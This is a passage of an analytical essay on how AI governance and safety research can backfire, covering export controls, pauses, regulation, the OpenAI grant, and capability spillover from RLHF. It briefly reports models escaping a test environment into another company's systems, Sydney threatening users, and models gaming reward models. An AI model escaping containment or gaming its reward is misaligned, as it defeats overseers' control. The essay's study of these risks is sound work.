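Events earlier in 2026 also count against the idea that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. In January, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes, the United States loosened its rules and began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming refusal. If American restrictions were the main cause, Beijing should have welcomed the chips, but it urged firms to buy Chinese and, by one report that Kok and colleagues cite, withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. China's five-year plans had also made technological self-reliance a priority before 2022. Someone who thinks the controls backfired can still answer that by 2026 Beijing had already learned never to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

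The evidence from earlier cases is inconclusive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. It also cites a Brookings Institution argument that the chip controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

Whether the export controls reduce risk overall may depend largely on when dangerous AI arrives. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, with the memory shortage easing towards the end of that period. The controls delay China first and may make it a stronger rival later. Somebody who expects AGI before 2030 should therefore give most weight to the delay, while somebody who expects it in the 2040s has more reason to worry about the industry that the controls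 helped to create.

Even a successful delay lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the country in front takes more care than the one behind. There is a little evidence that it might. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. The model was much less capable than the best American ones, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyber-attacks. But the chip controls do nothing to make American developers use their lead to work on safety.

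The same figures are fairly reassuring about ordinary safety regulation. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. American developers trying to escape a strict law would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere, so the 44% exodus in the example above would take years. Relocation is still possible, since Chinese firms moved some of their computing to Malaysia and other countries when Chinese and American rules left them short.

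### A pause followed by a rush

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading developers did. Later that year, Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause could make things worse even if governments enforced it.

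Part of her argument concerns unused computing power, often called an overhang. While developers aren't allowed to train larger models, chipmakers go on selling better chips and researchers go on finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this at once. Suppose the largest training run normally uses four times as much computing power each year, and a one-year pause begins when it stands at 1 unit. Without the pause, developers would have gone from 1 to 4 over the year, perhaps by way of 1.5, 2 and 3. With it, they wait at 1 and then jump straight to 4. The pause has bought no lasting delay, and people have lost the chance to find out what goes wrong with the models in between. Safety researchers have also had to spend the year studying old models. (Some technical researchers defend work that speeds up AI on much the same grounds.)

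The calculation assumes that investment continues as before, which is doubtful. A company that can't use more chips for training has less reason to buy them. If the stock of computing power only doubles during the year instead of quadrupling, developers come out of the pause with 2 units, and at the normal rate of growth they stay six months behind permanently. They also may not manage the jump on the first day, because engineers learn to run very large training jobs by running slightly smaller ones. And developers can use chips they can't train on to answer customers' questions, which makes the industry richer but leaves fewer chips idle.

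A government could also prevent the jump by allowing training runs to double in size at most every six months after the pause. Developers would then pass through the intermediate sizes and stay a full year behind. But officials who couldn't sustain the pause might find this limit just as hard to enforce. The outcome depends on how the pause ends, and advocates who win a pause have little control over that.

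In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found no clear case. Nuclear testing is perhaps the closest. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but their laboratories went on designing weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, compared with 116 in 1958. The pause was not a clear failure, because in 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The crisis over Berlin also had a lot to do with the Soviet decision to resume, so the case shows that a rush can follow a pause, but not that the pause caused it.

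People also sometimes overstate this argument. Even in the worst version of the example, AI reaches the same level on the same date as it would have without the pause. All the harm comes from the sudden jump, so the amount of harm depends on how much people would have learned from the models in between.

### Rules that fit the wrong problem

Even if a law doesn't push development elsewhere, it can require the wrong things. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how developers contain and use their models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models escaped and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. A law requiring more safety tests before release would not have prevented this, because the models escaped during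 a test, and it might have led to more such tests.

Technical thresholds also go out of date. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This is a sensible proxy when capability depends mainly on the size of the training run, but it becomes less reliable as developers find ways to get the same capability from smaller runs, or to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when somebody uses it.

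Other critics fear that strict rules protect the largest firms. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and many people suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. Compliance has fixed costs, which are harder for small firms to bear. If a licence required $5 million in legal and audit fees, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of one earning $10 million. The surviving firms would then have more money for lobbying and a reason to defend the licence, whether or not it improved safety.

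Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives some evidence that a policy can make things worse even when it succeeds. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites dropped 15% of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

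The objection that licensing protects large companies from competition is weaker than it sounds for advanced AI, because so few companies can afford the largest training runs anyway. A licence that applies only to those companies has no effect on small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought California's SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they expected it to protect them. The objection would be stronger if the licensing threshold were low enough to cover small firms, or if it stayed fixed while training became cheaper, since it would gradually cover more of them.

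These problems would matter less if legislators could easily correct their mistakes. The AI Act is a useful test, because parts of it changed before they applied. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to public benefits, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A second group, covering AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, was to follow a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the first group by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

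So lock-in was weaker here than many opponents of regulation assume. The EU changed a major law about eight months after the Commission proposed the change, but only six days before the first duties applied, when many companies had already paid to prepare for them. The Omnibus also mostly changed when companies must comply, and it is easier to agree on a delay than on a better definition of "high-risk". It did tighten the law by adding bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A funder can reasonably expect European legislators to postpone a costly rule under pressure, but the case is much weaker evidence that they would replace an ineffective rule that nobody minds.

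### Power in the hands of the overseer

A government can use its power to stop dangerous models to block harmless ones too, or to punish a company it dislikes. Two conflicts between the United States government and Anthropic in 2026 made this concern much less hypothetical.

The first concerned the military. Anthropic refused to let its products be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. In March the government declared it a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed officials to bar contractors from using its products. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled one of the designations unlawful and called it retaliation against a critic. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according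 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has challenged that ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the court treated Anthropic's limits on how customers use its models as a possible supply-chain risk even without hostile intent. If that stands, a developer can lose government business because of its own safety limits.

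The second began on a Friday evening in June, when Anthropic received an order to cut off its two newest models from every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

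In both cases the government used existing export and procurement laws, which no AI safety campaign created, so neither case shows that a safety project did harm. But they do show how officials may use broad discretion over AI. Advocates who ask for emergency powers have to consider how a hostile or frightened official would use them, possibly in an administration that takes office years after the law passes.

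Advocates of oversight can draw the opposite lesson from the same cases. Both orders relied on vague powers, and a statute with published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would have restrained the government more than the existing law did. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). Power can also concentrate without oversight. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and licensing played no part in that.

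The worry is most serious for proposals to put all AGI development into one national or international project. Such a project could end the race between companies, and outsiders would have far fewer sites to inspect. It would also give whoever controlled it an unprecedented advantage, and a government that used this to stay in power might be impossible to remove. Whether to accept that danger depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is if many organisations build AGI independently, so people who put the chance at 50% will tolerate a concentration of power that others, who put it at 1%, consider reckless.

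### Funding and alarming the people who build AGI

Some governance projects try to influence a developer from the inside. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit, more to gain influence than to fund research. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its work on safety and governance, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. Muehlhauser later classed between 35% and 90% of the grant as support for AI governance, though he called all such figures guesses. That range is too wide to show whether the grant, one of the most controversial in AI safety, was mostly a governance project or mostly a technical one.

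Benjamin Hoffman objected almost at once, arguing in *OpenAI Makes Humanity Less Safe* (2017) that another well-funded laboratory would add to the race towards AGI. To many people, later events seemed to bear him out. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and its release of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed Google and others to move faster. On this view, the grant gave money and respectability to the organisation that did most to start the race its funders feared. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. If the grant's main benefit was meant to be influence over OpenAI's governance, that influence proved rather fragile.

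But a grant can fail to do good without doing harm. OpenAI has put its total donations from those years at about $130 million, so the grant made up nearly a quarter of them, but Microsoft's first investment alone was more than thirty times as large as the grant. Without Open Philanthropy's money, OpenAI might have needed a commercial partner slightly earlier, but it seems very unlikely that it would have closed. The grant may have helped OpenAI more by making it a respectable employer for people who worried about AGI, though that effect is much harder to measure. Some of those people did valuable safety research there, and several left in 2021 to found Anthropic, which added a developer with a stronger interest in safety but also another competitor in the race.

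Warnings can have a similar effect without any grant. An advocate who wants to persuade people that AGI could destroy the world has to convince them that it is possible and extremely powerful, and some of them respond by wanting to build it first. Elon Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, the year before he helped found OpenAI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, might have done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested so many people in it and had helped DeepMind, now part of Google, get early funding. Altman enjoys provoking his critics and has an obvious interest in this version of events, but the timing is consistent with it.

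Governments can also respond to warnings about AGI by trying to build it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to do this. The best defence of the warnings is that the race would have started anyway, because neural networks were improving quickly after 2012 and large companies could see the profits. The early warnings also gave safety researchers several years to begin work. If this defence is right, the harm is the number of months by which the warnings brought AGI forward. That should be weighed against the benefit of starting safety work earlier, though nobody has a good estimate of either.

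### Promises that a company can withdraw

A governance project can also get a company to make a promise that the company later weakens. In 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested AI models and is now called METR, promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and which safeguards it will need before going further. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September and said that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks.

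In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reasoning, familiar from Muehlhauser's question, is that a careful developer that stops alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. But competitors are likely to be close behind when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, so the condition removes the promise when people would most want it.

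The pledge did harm if it led others to do less. A legislator who believes that companies have already agreed to pause may see no need for a law. An employee may join a company partly because of such a promise, and a donor may decide that the problem is already being handled. By the time the company changes its mind, all of them have lost two or three years. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it happened on a large scale. California's legislature passed SB 1047 less than a year after Anthropic's first policy, and Governor Newsom vetoed it for other reasons.

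The voluntary policies also gave legislators something to build on. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which would have made little sense if no company had ever written one. But a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, so the law wouldn't have prevented a company from dropping the pledge to pause.

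### Do many vetoes filter out bad policies?

People who worry less about policy projects often point out that a bill has to get past committees, two chambers, an executive, industry lobbyists and perhaps the courts. Many of the people involved have reasons to look for its faults, so a really bad idea should fail at some stage.

This is a good argument, and a simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and four groups must each approve a proposal before it passes. Each group approves 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones, which is only modestly better than chance. If the groups decide independently, about 13% of the good proposals pass and under 3% of the bad ones, so 84% of the policies that pass are good. In the formula for a project's value, requiring all four approvals lowers p, the chance of having any effect, and raises s, the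 chance that the effect is good.

But if the four groups all rely on the same experts or fear the same rival, they may all make the same decision. They are then little better than one group, and only 60% of the policies that pass are good. Something like this can happen in a crisis, when nobody wants to be the person who blocked a safety measure. It can also happen when nobody can tell whether a policy's long-run effects will be good or bad. No lobbyist or committee knows whether chip controls will make China more dangerous in 2035, so involving more lobbyists and committees doesn't help.

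The groups also judge proposals mainly by their own interests. Large developers will tend to object to a costly rule whether or not it makes the world safer, and may welcome one that hurts only their smaller competitors. Some of the people affected have no vote, including future generations and the foreign users whom the order cut off from Anthropic's models. Bargaining can also turn a good proposal into a bad one if opponents remove its enforcement but keep a name that reassures the public. Once a policy is in force, many of the same groups have to agree to repeal it.

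Many of the decisions described here never went through such a process. The Commerce Department writes chip rules itself, and it wrote the June order to Anthropic without a vote in Congress. One foundation decided to fund OpenAI, and one company decided to drop its pledge to pause. The AI Act did have to get past many interested parties, who kept bargaining over it until six days before its high-risk duties were due to begin. The number of vetoes can reassure a funder somewhat when a grantee is working on an ordinary bill, but much less when the grantee plans to persuade one official, one donor or one chief executive.

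## How technical safety research can speed up dangerous AI

Once a safety researcher publishes a method, every developer can use it without anyone's approval, and many will use it for whatever earns money. A safety project's results can therefore make AI systems more powerful, or bring powerful ones sooner, even if nobody misuses them. The results that do this are called capability spillover.

Suppose a chatbot ignores its instructions one time in five, and a safety team finds a training method that cuts this to one time in fifty. The chatbot is now more controllable, as the team intended. It is also more useful, because a business can give it a task without checking every answer, so more businesses pay for it. Investors see the revenue and fund more chips and engineers, and the company trains a more powerful model sooner than it otherwise could have.

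The effect can shrink at every step. Suppose the chatbot's commercial success brings AGI forward by ten weeks. If the method accounts for half of that success, and other people would have supplied four-fifths of the method's contribution anyway, the team has sped up AGI by 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 week. People who disagree about spillover usually disagree about one of these three numbers, sometimes without saying which.

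### Time that nobody can buy back

Many safety researchers are willing to advance capabilities somewhat as long as their work helps alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this is usually a bad tradeoff, and he uses a simple model to explain why.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Working in parallel, 180 people could do 900 of these in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra staff can't shorten because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away and somebody starts on each chain today, they finish a year before it arrives. Now suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives a year before the chains are finished, when researchers have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years but still don't have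 a solution.

Soares counts most observation of current models as parallel work, because a thousand people can observe a thousand models at once. For him, the serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He expects some of this work to need a new generation of researchers, who learn a flawed theory well enough to see what should replace it.

In this model, a project matters through its effect on the time to spare, which is the number of years until AGI minus the length of the longest unfinished chain. It therefore doesn't help to say that a project produces two units of alignment for every unit of capabilities.

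| Project | Years until AGI | Longest chain (years) | Time to spare (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Completes all the parallel work, brings AGI forward by 2 years | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| Shortens one chain by 3 years, brings AGI forward by 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Shortens all four chains by 3 years, brings AGI forward by 1 | 25 | 22 | 3 |

The result depends heavily on the length of the chains. If the longest chain took ten years, losing two years out of 26 would hardly matter. Soares judges the length from the history of mathematics and physics, where some ideas needed decades, and he considers 25 years fairly quick. But nobody has measured how much of alignment is serial in this way, and many researchers doubt that they need a deep theory of minds.

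The model also assumes that people are already working on the chains. If nobody is, two extra years before AGI add no progress on them. The model treats a year of research now as equal to a year later, but Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because only then can they study the failures they worry about. Soares doubts that they would have more than a handful of years at that point.

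Finally, assuming a known date for AGI makes the loss of time look all-or-nothing. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 60 years from now. The chance of finishing 25 years of work before it arrives is then 35 in 50, or 70%. Bringing every possible date forward by two years reduces that chance to 66%, while one week reduces it by about 0.04 percentage points. The benefits of a project that brings AGI forward by a week could easily outweigh that reduction. So Soares has a good argument against assuming that alignment progress can always make up for lost time, but it counts against a particular project only if that project brings AGI noticeably closer.

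### Learning from human feedback

The main historical test of whether safety research can speed up dangerous AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers helped develop it, and it became a standard part of making a chatbot.

A language model first learns to predict text. That leaves it able to imitate a helpful answer, but just as ready to imitate a rude or evasive one. Developers can improve it by training it on good answers that people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, people also compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

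P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the model tends to find answers that please the reward model but not people.

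Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appeals to safety researchers because people can often recognise helpful and honest behaviour, even though nobody can write a formula for it. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, but never thought it would be enough. People may be unable to judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and such a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted RLHF to be a foundation for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

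The commercial value of RLHF became obvious with InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with the technique. *What just happened?* (Richard Ngo, 2026) quotes the announcement, which reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them costs more to run. For these raters, a safety technique had more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

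The comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, pointed out to Ngo that OpenAI had trained the small model on its labellers' preferences, which gave it an advantage when labellers judged the results. Ngo later accepted that allowing for this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. InstructGPT had also learned from written examples, so comparing it with ordinary GPT-3 can't separate their effect from that of RLHF. Ngo thinks the larger model had supervised fine-tuning too, which would make the comparison fairer, but OpenAI's announcement describes it only as GPT-3. The labellers were judging which answer they liked, so the result doesn't mean that the small model could solve harder problems than the large one.

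### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without it?

The dispute over RLHF is largely about how much it contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thinks RLHF made only a modest difference to the business at that time, and that ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. He thinks ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He also expected other people to develop RLHF before long. His wild guess is that his work on RLHF and his early work on language models together brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

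Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which came out about two and a half years later. By his account, no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF before ChatGPT except Anthropic, much of whose staff came from OpenAI. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI.

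Christiano at first found that figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka were counting different things. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion added only 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying that factor by Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks.

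By then they agreed much more about the effect of ChatGPT than about how much of it was due to RLHF. One relevant comparison was between two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the model's own answers that people rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. One commenter had found conversations with the earlier version unimpressive, and ChatGPT much better from its first day. Both versions had learned from human ratings, so the comparison can at best show the effect of the reinforcement learning step, not of RLHF as a whole. Even that effect is uncertain, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between versions.

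Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which threatened and insulted some users. One well-informed outsider guessed that Microsoft had relied on supervised training. If that is right, Sydney was an example of a chatbot built with the next best method, and Habryka considered it commercially unviable. This would be good evidence against Christiano's view, though a rushed release could also explain much of what went wrong.

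They also disagreed about what would have happened without the safety researchers. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a specialist in reinforcement learning who would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. The same problem arises whenever safety researchers judge their impact by what other safety researchers would have done anyway. If five teams each build a chatbot because the other four are going to, every team can say it made no difference, even though there would be no chatbot if all five held back.

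Suppose RLHF alone brought AGI forward by ten weeks, the upper estimate. In the earlier example, where AGI might arrive at any time over fifty years, this would lower the chance of finishing alignment in time by about 0.4 percentage points. That is an enormous harm for one line of research, but it would be worth accepting if RLHF raised the chance of success by a full percentage point in some other way. The 2023 estimates may also be too low. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of the growth in America's real output in the first nine months of 2025. ChatGPT can't account for all of that, since later models were much more capable, but neither side expected a boom this large when they settled on $10 billion.

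### Alignment researchers at three companies

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, gives a history that covers far more than RLHF. He argues that people who described their work as alignment research helped all three leading developers build their first serious chatbots.

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to make language models much larger, partly on the grounds that alignment researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, recalled that when models wouldn't follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. By 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, which could look things up on the internet. Some people justified this as alignment work because a model that can check facts should be more honest. ChatGPT,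 which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", inherited much of WebGPT's code.

DeepMind concentrated on agents in simulated worlds until Irving joined and pressed it to take language seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, its first large language model, and Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, later said that the raw models weren't compelling to talk to and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that Anthropic had to build the assistant before it had anything to align, and that the assistant was the predecessor of Claude, its commercial model.

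Ngo argues that the justifications for this acceleration were too easy to adapt to whatever a researcher already wanted to do, though he doesn't claim to know that the acceleration made the world worse. Someone who wanted to build larger models could say that they were needed for safety research, or that they were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, and then add reinforcement learning later. He includes his younger self in the criticism, and says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

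Ngo's history relies a good deal on memory and on guesses about motives, and he corrected parts of it after publication. He withdrew his criticism of Amodei for publishing a paper on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei had opposed its release. Another reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF for measuring how badly the method failed when pushed too far. Ngo called this surprising evidence, and it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

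Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise more capable AI systems, gave the most substantial reply in the comments on *What just happened?*. He agreed that alignment research had sped up AI development by making AI more valuable. He thought this was almost inevitable, since many of the worst faults of AI products are alignment faults. But he wanted Ngo to count the benefits as well. Marks thinks earlier safety work contributed substantially to two of them: present-day systems mostly don't do the damage they could, and they write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor.

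Ngo replied that things had gone better than he expected, but mostly through luck. Neither of them can settle the disagreement. People can count the chatbots that came out of safety research, but the catastrophes it prevented or only brought closer leave no record. Counting only the visible effects will make RLHF look like a very good capabilities project and little else, which seems unfair.

Another commenter went further than Marks and argued that companies can't sell a model they can't control, so alignment is always one of the main obstacles to deploying one model and paying for the next. The commenter used this to argue that companies would have had to do the work anyway, but it also implies that whoever removes the obstacle speeds up both deployment and the development of later models. Marks thought customers cared much more about intelligence than alignment. If he is right, the benefit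 to the company and the spillover are both smaller than the commenter's argument suggests.

### Is it better to speed up now and slow down later?

Some of the researchers in Ngo's history defended their work more directly with the overhang argument that critics of an AI pause also use. They said that if safety researchers avoided improving language models, progress would be faster and more abrupt later. Christiano made this argument about RLHF, and said he would much rather live in a world where training a transformative model cost $10 billion than one where it cost $1 billion.

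Ngo thinks people used the overhang argument to excuse speeding up whichever part of AI they happened to work on. A researcher could justify improving algorithms by saying that chips were the real limit, while an investor could justify financing chips by saying that ideas were. Sam Altman told Ngo that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power, and then turned out to be planning to raise enormous sums for chip factories.

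Several commenters thought Ngo had misunderstood the defence, which is more about how long the most dangerous period lasts than when it begins. Suppose the step from barely dangerous AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI takes 400 units of computing. If researchers speed up algorithms, they might begin that step in 2030, with 100 units available each year, and finish it in 2034. If they hold back, they might begin in 2034, with 400 units a year, and finish in 2035. Speeding up brings overwhelmingly powerful AI one year earlier, but gives safety researchers four years with barely dangerous systems instead of one. Christiano would probably accept that exchange, but Soares, who has in mind chains of research that take 25 years, would refuse it.

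The example only works if speeding up algorithms doesn't also lead to more chips. If early success attracts enough investment to make 400 units a year available by 2030, AI goes from barely dangerous to overwhelming in 2031. The researchers then lose four years overall without gaining any time with dangerous systems. This has partly happened. One commenter who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing now considered recent history reasonable evidence against it. Another noted that AI may begin to improve itself just when spending on hardware is growing fastest, so people would have used up the overhang at nearly the worst possible time.

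### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure how well alignment can be separated from capabilities on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report their progress. They combined each language model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

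A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the usual formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Someone who knew only how capable these models were could predict most of the safety ranking.

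In a comment on *What just happened?*, a co-author of the study wrote that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated highly with general capability. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the tests of human preference that developers use to judge the results of RLHF. A company could therefore announce progress on safety when it had only trained a larger model.

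The study is about tests, so a high correlation doesn't show that a safety project made any model more capable. It may only mean that more capable models are better at the task, in which case companies will probably solve the problem without a donor's help. A correlation across many models also doesn't show what a particular method does. Researchers might make a model more truthful without changing its general ability, even on a benchmark where more capable models usually score higher. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety either, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

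The "half" is a share of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues chose, so it is weak evidence about what share of safety research has spillover. They also tested only models from 2024 or earlier. When a reader asked for results from 2025 and 2026, nobody in the thread had any. It still seems sensible to ask, as Ren and colleagues do, that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, so that other people don't have to rely on an argument about why the benchmark matters.

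### Which kinds of research spill over most

Training methods carry the clearest risk because developers can put them straight into products. After RLHF was developed, Anthropic had AI systems give some of the feedback instead of people, which made the process cheaper. Ngo expects the same from research on judging answers that are hard to check, such as the quality of a long report. He thinks judging such answers may be the next big bottleneck for capabilities, and that the methods will be good enough to train current models but not to supervise much more powerful ones. He could be wrong on either point.

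Some indirect evidence comes from Marks at Anthropic, who wrote that he now publishes less of his work, partly because some of it makes models more commercially valuable and colleagues would object to giving it away. Keeping such work secret slows its spread to rivals, but Anthropic still benefits. Marks also says that companies can often move other researchers onto commercially useful alignment work. A donor who funds this work may therefore cause little spillover, but only because the company would have done it anyway.

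The LessWrong commenter Raemon similarly argues that companies will eventually fix problems that they and their customers can see, because they have every reason to. On this view, safety researchers who fix these problems early speed up AI development without gaining any time, while problems that are hard to see need every available year. Another commenter objected that a problem can be visible enough for a company to fix but not alarming enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. In that case, early work on it is useful, though probably less useful than it looks.

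Most theoretical research has no commercial use, but a real advance in understanding intelligence could speed up AI a great deal. Soares worries much less about theory than about training methods. He thinks that theory advances the serial work, and that mainstream engineers are unlikely to notice a stray insight. Theorists are also more willing to keep a dangerous result to themselves, and MIRI made secrecy its default for fear of publishing one. Soares works at an institute that does this kind of research, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but the argument about incentives seems right. People whose careers depend on setting records on public benchmarks will find it harder to keep quiet.

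Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, carries an intermediate risk of speeding up dangerous AI. Most of its results explain models without improving them, but some have also helped developers design new ones. Anthropic's researchers identified small circuits called induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, and the designers of Mamba, a rival to the transformer architecture, later used a test based on them to check their design. Researchers also have a reason to seek practical applications. Marks says that many interpretability researchers consider their field full of shoddy work, and argues that practical applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones. He may well be right, but the applications that prove an insight is real will often be ones that a company can sell.

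Evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves, usually have less direct spillover, because a measurement doesn't change the model. A good one can still give engineers a target. If a safety group publishes a thousand difficult research tasks with automatic scoring, to warn people when AI can do research, developers can train their models on similar tasks. The group can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks private. (Testing and publication can also do harm in ways that have nothing to do with faster progress.)

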